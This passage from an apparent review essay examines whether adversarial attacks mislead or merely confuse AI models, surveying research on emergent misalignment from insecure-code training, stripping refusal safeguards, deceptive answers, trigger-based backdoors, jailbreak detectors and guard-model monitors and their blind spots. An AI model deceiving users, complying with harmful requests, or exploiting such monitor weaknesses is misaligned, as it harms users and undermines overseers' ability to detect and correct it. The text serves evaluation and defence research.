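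In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on code with security flaws. As a control, they trained separate copies on secure code. GPT-4o then scored 30 replies to each of eight open-ended questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Alignment: before | Alignment: secure code | Alignment: insecure code | Coherence: before | Coherence: secure code | Coherence: insecure code |
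|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered Qwen3's coherence from 98.8 to 51.2, but training on harmless code lowered it at least as much, to 45.6. The 5.6-point difference between the two versions could easily be chance, whereas the 21-point difference in alignment is much too large for that. The insecure code made Qwen3 misbehave, but training on either kind of code made it incoherent. Without the harmless code as a control, the incoherence would have seemed to be an effect of the harmful training. Qwen3 may have started answering ordinary questions with code, as both versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 did before Costa and Vicente dropped that model from the study.

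GPT-4o is the clearest case of misbehaviour without incoherence. Its alignment was 28 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, but its coherence stayed above 95. In Qwen3.5, harmful training reduced coherence much more than the control did. Its alignment score is less reliable, because only 140 of the 240 replies received a usable score. Depending on how the other 100 would have scored, the average over all replies could be anywhere from 31 to 73.

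A coherent reply doesn't show that the model would give the same answer again. Costa and Vicente also had the models play 100 different characters and rate each of 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, its highest and lowest ratings differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and statement, compared with 2 after fine-tuning on secure code and 0 before any fine-tuning. Yet none of the four models scored detectably worse on a test of general knowledge.

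Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training weakens a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, and may also shift it towards a worse character. If so, a model can misbehave and be confused at the same time, so evidence of one doesn't count against the other.

The scores also depend on the questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. On the standard eight questions, fewer than 0.4% of its replies were misaligned. When the researchers also asked for the answer to be formatted as Python code, which resembled the training data, the share rose to 25.0%. A model can therefore score well on both scales and still misbehave when prompted differently.

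### Does the same wrong answer come back?

An attack that misleads a model should produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, while one that confuses it should produce a scatter of answers. Suppose the model is asked the museum question ten times under each attack and chooses tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The error in the ten answers consists of bias, which is the error of the average answer, and variance, which is the spread of answers around that average.

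To calculate them, we first need the share of the ten answers that went to each city. The ideal share is 1 for Madrid and 0 for the others.

bias² = sum over cities of (share − ideal share)²

variance = 1 − sum over cities of share²

total error = bias² + variance

The total is the average Brier score of the ten answers, if each answer counts as giving the chosen city a probability of 1. The counts in the table are invented but fit the probabilities in the original example.

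| Attack | Madrid (correct) | Milan | Rome | Vienna | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled the model | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 10% |
| Confused the model | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 1.40 | 53% |

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They generally took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, on tasks covering science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. They did not use adversarial attacks.

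The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also less consistent than the shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

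The result may partly reflect the questions. The blog post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can probably justify more of the answer options than a short one. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model produced them. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that variance combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

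Hägele and colleagues treat bias as the counterpart of misalignment. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises the more basic objection that a model may be consistently wrong because it lacks the ability to be right. By Hägele and colleagues' measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. A commenter writing for the "Hot Mess" paper's side agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

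Error-incoherence is also a weak test for confusion because it depends on how often the model is right. In the calculation above, a model that guesses evenly among its options gets exactly 50%, however many options there are. If only one wrong answer ever appears, error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy. A model that answers Madrid seven times and Milan three times gets 70%, although all its errors are the same. Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic formula for their main results, so their exact values differ, but they report similar patterns with both formulas.

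For an attack, counting how often each wrong answer appears is more informative. All nine errors in the first row of the table are Milan, while the seven in the second row are spread over three cities. But a repeated error doesn't show that an attack caused it, because most of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues resampled were also repeated, without any attack.

Repeated sampling also partly measures confidence. When the answer is a single word, the ten samples only give a rough estimate of the model's token probabilities. Sampling adds more information when the provider hides those probabilities, or when the model reasons before it answers, since the reasoning can differ between attempts. It also requires some randomness. If the program always picks the most probable token, it will probably return Milan ten times under either attack.

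Jailbreaks pose a further problem because bias is defined only relative to a correct answer. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could measure how much the answers varied but not how far they were from a target. Harmful replies that vary widely in wording may all reflect the same firm willingness to comply.

### What the model still knows

A model that recognises a request as harmful and answers anyway has not misunderstood it. In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) looked for this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after removing the models' safeguards in three ways. They trained the models to imitate harmful replies, used reinforcement learning to reward harmful replies the models produced themselves, or edited the models' weights to suppress an internal signal linked to refusal. Like training on insecure code, all three methods change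 the model rather than the prompt.

All three methods made both models comply almost completely with harmful requests, with average harmfulness scores of about 4.6 to 5.0 out of 5. The researchers then asked each model to judge the same requests instead of answering them. Each model rated whether a request broke safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. The table compares these judgements with the models' percentage scores on school mathematics and following instructions.

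| Version | Judges requests to be harmful | Maths: Qwen | Maths: Llama | Instructions: Qwen | Instructions: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 71.3 | 84.6 | 68.9 | 60.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 69.4 | 81.5 | 66.8 | 60.9 |
| Suppressed refusal signal | Llama yes, Qwen less so | 69.4 | 84.2 | 69.5 | 60.9 |
| Imitation | Much less | 9.1 | 0.7 | 24.9 | 23.6 |

The models trained with reinforcement learning are a strong example of misbehaviour without confusion. They kept nearly all their mathematical ability, identified the requests as harmful and could describe how a safe model should respond, but still complied. The models trained by imitation were about as harmful but had lost much of their general ability, so a harmfulness score alone would not distinguish the two groups.

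The reinforcement-learning and imitation versions also responded differently to a safety reminder. When the prompt told the model to consider whether the request was unsafe, the reinforcement-learning versions became much less harmful. Qwen's harmfulness score dropped from 4.99 to 1.53, and Llama's from 4.98 to 2.56. The imitation versions' scores barely changed (4.54 to 4.29 for Qwen, 4.83 to 4.78 for Llama). Kabir and Tiganj attribute the difference to whether the model still recognises harm. But the imitation versions had also become much worse at following instructions in general, which could explain why they ignored this one. The same general damage might also explain why they judged the requests poorly.

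A correct judgement also doesn't show that the model used this knowledge when it replied to the request, because the researchers asked for the judgement and the reply separately. They read the judgements from the probabilities of the answer labels, so the test does measure a kind of confidence, but in the judgement about the request rather than in the reply.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) applied a similar idea to false answers by asking models for two numbers between 0 and 1 instead of a single confidence score. Belief is the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, and commitment is how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. An honest model that is unsure should report low belief and would have little reason to report high commitment, but a deceptive one might report low belief with high commitment.

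The researchers instructed three open-weight models to give false answers. When Qwen3-32B had to make a false answer appear honest, its average commitment on one benchmark was 0.44 and its average belief was 0.07. When it also had to sound as certain as possible, commitment rose to 0.85 while belief stayed low, at 0.05. A single question about confidence could have produced either the commitment figure or the belief figure, depending on how the model interpreted the question.

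The pattern also appeared when the prompt put a model under pressure to mislead but did not ask for a falsehood. Another language model judged from the reasoning and answers which replies were deceptive. In all eight comparisons, which covered Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, commitment exceeded belief on average for the deceptive replies but not for the others. Low belief identified the deceptive replies with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.88. The AUROC reached 0.99 when the researchers included instructed falsehoods, but some of that may come from differences between the instructions.

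The original prompt does not fully explain the low belief. When the researchers showed Qwen and GLM their own answers in a new conversation, belief averaged between 0.16 and 0.56 for deceptive answers and between 0.77 and 0.81 for the others. But the study compared deceptive answers with non-deceptive ones in general, not with honest guesses, so low belief might be just as common when a model is unsure. The gap between commitment and belief could better distinguish deception from doubt, but the study did not test this.

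The method failed in the case that most resembles an adversarial attack on the input. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes/no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant detail, such as a woman's name. With that trigger, versions of Gemma and Qwen were firmly wrong, but when asked, they rated their false answers as probably true, with average reported beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87 respectively. For the Qwen version, neither belief nor commitment separated false answers from correct ones much better than chance.

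## What limits these diagnostics in practice, and how should a test be run?

Measures based on token probabilities only work if the researcher can see those probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can see all of them, but users of a commercial model get only what the provider's interface returns. Rubenbauer and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that most commercial interfaces return log-probabilities, and gave OpenAI's as an example. By the end of the year, the interfaces for several leading models from OpenAI and Google no longer returned them.

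| Models | Can users get token probabilities? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning switched off, and not reliably |
| Gemini 2.5 | Users' reports conflict |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash | No, according to users |

The GPT-6 entries come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which states that developers can request log-probabilities only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms the restriction for GPT-6 Astra but does not mention log-probabilities for GPT-6.2, released on 17 November. The documentation for AI SDK, a third-party programming toolkit, lists log-probabilities as unsupported on GPT-6 and every later model, which conflicts with OpenAI's guide.

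The Google entries rest on posts in the company's developer forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported getting no logprobs from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user quoted an error message to the same effect for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and another found that Gemini 2.5 had also stopped returning them.

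Partial access to log-probabilities can also be a problem. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could get the log-probability of each token that GPT-5.2 wrote, but requests for two or more alternative tokens failed. The log-probabilities of the written tokens are enough to calculate output confidence, but when the model answers wrongly, measuring support for the correct answer requires the log-probability of a token it did not write.

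Switching reasoning off to get the probabilities changes the model's behaviour. When researchers put false comments on web pages, GPT-6 Luna answered correctly on 96% of the attacked pages with reasoning and 69% without. A confidence gap measured without reasoning may therefore not apply to the model as people normally use it.

### Hidden reasoning, temperature and long answers

Reasoning makes confidence hard to measure even with full access. The probability of an answer token depends on the text before it, and once a model has reasoned its way to "Milan", it will probably write "Milan" with near certainty. The overall probability of an answer is an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have followed:

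P(answer) = sum over lines of reasoning of P(reasoning) × P(answer, given that reasoning)

Suppose an attacked model concludes that the Prado is in Milan in 60% of its attempts and in Madrid in the other 40%, each time with an output confidence of 0.99. The overall probability of Milan is about 0.60, but a researcher can discover this only by running the question repeatedly.

Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, changes the probabilities in the same way as the temperature scaling used to detect jailbreaks. After the first attack on the museum question, Milan's probability changes from 0.85 to 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.58 at a temperature of 2. Clean and attacked runs should therefore use the same temperature, and a study should report whether its probabilities were measured before or after temperature was applied. OpenAI does not let users set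 the temperature when GPT-6 models reason, so researchers can repeat a question but can't control how much the answers vary.

Long answers often have no single correct version, which makes accuracy and support for the correct answer hard to define. Hussain and colleagues dealt with this on AVSD by having the model gpt-oss-20b compare each video description with written captions and dialogue. The judge was not given the video, so it might mark a true detail as an error if that detail was missing from the text. Sequence confidence is also hard to interpret, because it depends largely on how many ways a description can be worded. A fixed-choice question about one fact in the video would be easier to interpret.

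### No clean version to compare

A researcher can calculate a confidence gap because they have both the clean and the attacked input, but a deployed system receives only one input, with no indication of which kind it is. If VideoLLaMA2 answers with a confidence of 0.85, its operator can't tell whether an attack lowered the confidence from 0.93 or the model's confidence is always lower on that question.

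The operator can instead compare the score with those of typical harmless inputs, as SENTRY does, but SENTRY's threshold falsely flags about a quarter of harmless prompts.

Another option is to roughly approximate the clean input, for example by muting the sound and asking the question again. But muting also changes the answers to many legitimate questions about the sound, so a changed answer is only weak evidence of an attack.

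### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks, raises a false alarm on 5% of clean inputs, and receives one attack in every 1,000 inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are right, or 1.8%. In general,

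share of alarms that are right = da / [da + f(1 − a)]

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and a the share of inputs that are attacks. The same detector looks far better on a test set with many attacks.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 3 | 90% |

In Rubenbauer and colleagues' main test, a third of the prompts were jailbreaks, and between 53 and 82% of SENTRY's alarms were correct, depending on the model. On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY caught every successful jailbreak, and 72% of its alarms were correct. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak and the rest were harmless, only about one alarm in 250 (0.4%) would be correct at the same threshold.

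If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks can raise a false alarm on no more than about one clean input in 1,100 if at least half of its alarms are to be right. A detector with more false alarms can still be useful for deciding which inputs deserve a second check. If it catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean inputs, an alarm raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 1.8%. A second alarm from an equally good, independent detector would raise it to 24%, but two confidence scores from the same model are unlikely to be independent.

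### What an uncertainty score adds to a monitor

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how much an uncertainty score helps a guard model, a model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They trained guard models on common kinds of harmful conversation and tested them on seven kinds absent from the training data. These included jailbreaks, extreme flattery, insecure code, false claims about using software tools, and attempts to control the user.

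For the uncertainty score, they asked a model trained only to follow general instructions how certain it was that a conversation met a set of principles. They added this score to the guard model's score, with a weight chosen so that detection of familiar kinds of harm would not get worse. In every case, they set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of harmful conversations detected.

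| Base model | Average: guard alone | Average: with uncertainty | Jailbreaks: guard alone | Jailbreaks: with uncertainty | Controlling replies: guard alone | Controlling replies: with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5 | 29.9 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 72.0 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8 | 41.2 | 46.3 | 52.5 | 82.7 | 77.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4 | 42.4 | 49.5 | 56.0 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
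| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3 | 28.3 | 12.4 | 11.3 | 60.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 40.5 | 77.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0 | 38.9 | 32.0 | 50.4 | 86.3 | 70.8 |

Average detection rose by at most 2.9 points and fell by 1.0 point for the smallest Qwen model. These averages include an eighth set, made up of familiar kinds of harm, which the guard models already detected well. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, Gemma 2 9B improved from 31.3% to 34.0%.

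The small average changes combine large changes in opposite directions. With the uncertainty score, Qwen2.5 32B's detection rate rose 18 percentage points for jailbreaks but fell 15 points for controlling replies. An operator concerned mainly about jailbreaks might therefore find the score worthwhile. But if one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, Gemma 2 9B's gain in average detection would raise the share of alarms that were correct only from 3.7% to 4.0%.

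The benchmark doesn't test the confidence gap directly, because the score reflects a monitor's uncertainty about a conversation rather than that of the model that wrote the reply. Feng and colleagues also tried two measures of how unusual a conversation is, its perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal activations and those it produces on familiar safe conversations.

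Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity to the Gemma 2 9B guard model raised average detection to 45.7%, but the monitor then flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations in Swahili. With Mahalanobis distance alone, it flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced this to 7.6%. Perplexity helped little when only a few tokens in a long conversation were unusual, because it averages over all the tokens. Sequence confidence can hide doubt about a single word for the same reason.

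### Conditions for a sound test

A laboratory test can avoid many of these problems because the researcher controls the input. To find out whether an attack misled a model or left it unsure, the test needs five conditions.

| Condition | What the researcher does | What comparing it with the attacked condition isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Runs the task unaltered | The total effect of the attack |
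| Attacked | Adds the attack | – |
| Random noise | Adds noise of the same size that nobody has tuned to the model | The effect of the attack's design, beyond that of any disturbance of this size |
| Input removed | Deletes the sound, picture or text that the answer depends on | Whether the attacked model behaves as it does when it lacks the information |
| Ordinary errors | Collects the questions the model gets wrong on clean inputs | Whether errors under attack are more confident than the model's usual errors |

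The noise used for comparison should match the attack's energy and, ideally, its mix of frequencies, because two sounds with the same peak volume can differ greatly in energy. In *SOUNDBREAK*, the program also rescales the combined recording to a fixed peak, so a loud added sound makes the original quieter. The noise has to go through the same step. For a text attack, the equivalent of this noise is a random suffix with the same number of tokens.

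There is also more than one way to remove the input. A model may treat a silent recording as evidence that nothing made a sound, so it is safer to test with both a silent recording and no recording.

The clean, attacked, noise and removal conditions should all use the same questions, so the researcher can calculate each difference question by question. Ordinary errors are a weaker comparison because they necessarily come from different and usually harder questions. They may also be scarce. For example, at its clean accuracy of 0.956 on AVQA, VideoLLaMA2 would make only about 88 errors in 2,000 questions.

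For each question, the researcher should record the probability of every option, which gives both the output confidence and the probability of the correct answer. The study should report the distributions and means of these values, and include failed attacks as well as successful ones. Repeated samples can show whether the same wrong answer recurs.

The researcher should also train the attack several times from different starting points. If only one universal sound is tested on 2,000 questions, a margin of error calculated over those questions doesn't show how much the result would change with another sound.

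### Three invented results

Suppose a researcher runs the test with 1,000 four-choice questions about recordings and tries two attacks of equal loudness on one model.

| Condition | Accuracy | Mean output confidence | Mean support for the correct answer | Errors with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 25% |
| Random noise | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 20% |
| Sound removed | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 8% |
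| Ordinary errors | 0 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Attack A | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 85% |
| Attack B | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 8% |

The results for attack A suggest that the model was misled, not merely made uncertain. Its accuracy is 0.08, well below the 0.35 it achieves without the sound and the 0.25 expected from guessing, so the attack has done more than remove information. Equally loud noise does far less damage. The model is also much more confident in these errors than in its ordinary ones. The confidence gap is only 0.05, which is informative because this model's confidence falls by 0.51 when it lacks the sound.

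The results of Attack B favour the "unsure" explanation, because they are almost the same as those with the sound removed. Failed attacks can provide further evidence. If mean confidence also fell to 0.46 on the questions that the model still answered correctly, the attack would have made the model less certain even where it did not change the answer.

Now suppose the researcher tries a third attack on a different model.

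| Condition | Accuracy | Mean output confidence | Mean support for the correct answer | Errors with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 75% |
| Random noise | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 70% |
| Sound removed | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 72% |
| Ordinary errors | 0 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 75% |
| Attack C | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 74% |

These results don't show whether attack C misleads the model or only drowns out the sound. The confidence gap under the attack is 0.06, smaller than the 0.08 in *SOUNDBREAK*, but removing the sound produces a gap of only 0.07. The model is confident whether or not it has the sound, so its confidence can't show what the attack did. The fall in accuracy is consistent with drowning out the sound, but an attack that misleads the model on some questions could happen to produce the same figure.

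It might help to compare the model's individual answers under attack C with those it gives without the sound. If the wrong answers are mostly the same, the model is probably giving its default answers. If they differ and recur across samples, the attack has more likely pushed the model towards them.

### What published studies have tested

Published studies of multimodal models have tested some of these conditions separately. Grace and Wang removed the recordings from audio questions without attacking the models, and other researchers masked recordings with noise. No published study appears to have compared confidence across all five conditions on a multimodal model.

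Hussain and colleagues report neither a noise condition nor a missing-sound condition. Their closest test used sounds trained on other models. Sounds made for Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni changed only 1.97% and 1.80% of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers, compared with 10.27% for a sound with the same aim made for VideoLLaMA2. This suggests that an added sound does little harm unless it is tuned to the model. But they don't report how loud the Qwen sounds were or how confident VideoLLaMA2 was when given them.

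The missing controls would need little computing time. Training one attack took 20 to 25 hours on a graphics processor, and the whole study took about 2,500 hours. Testing VideoLLaMA2 with silence, or with the original recording of ringing bells scaled to the energy of the combined attack, would require no training. Training the combined attack three more times from different starting points would take about 60 to 75 hours.
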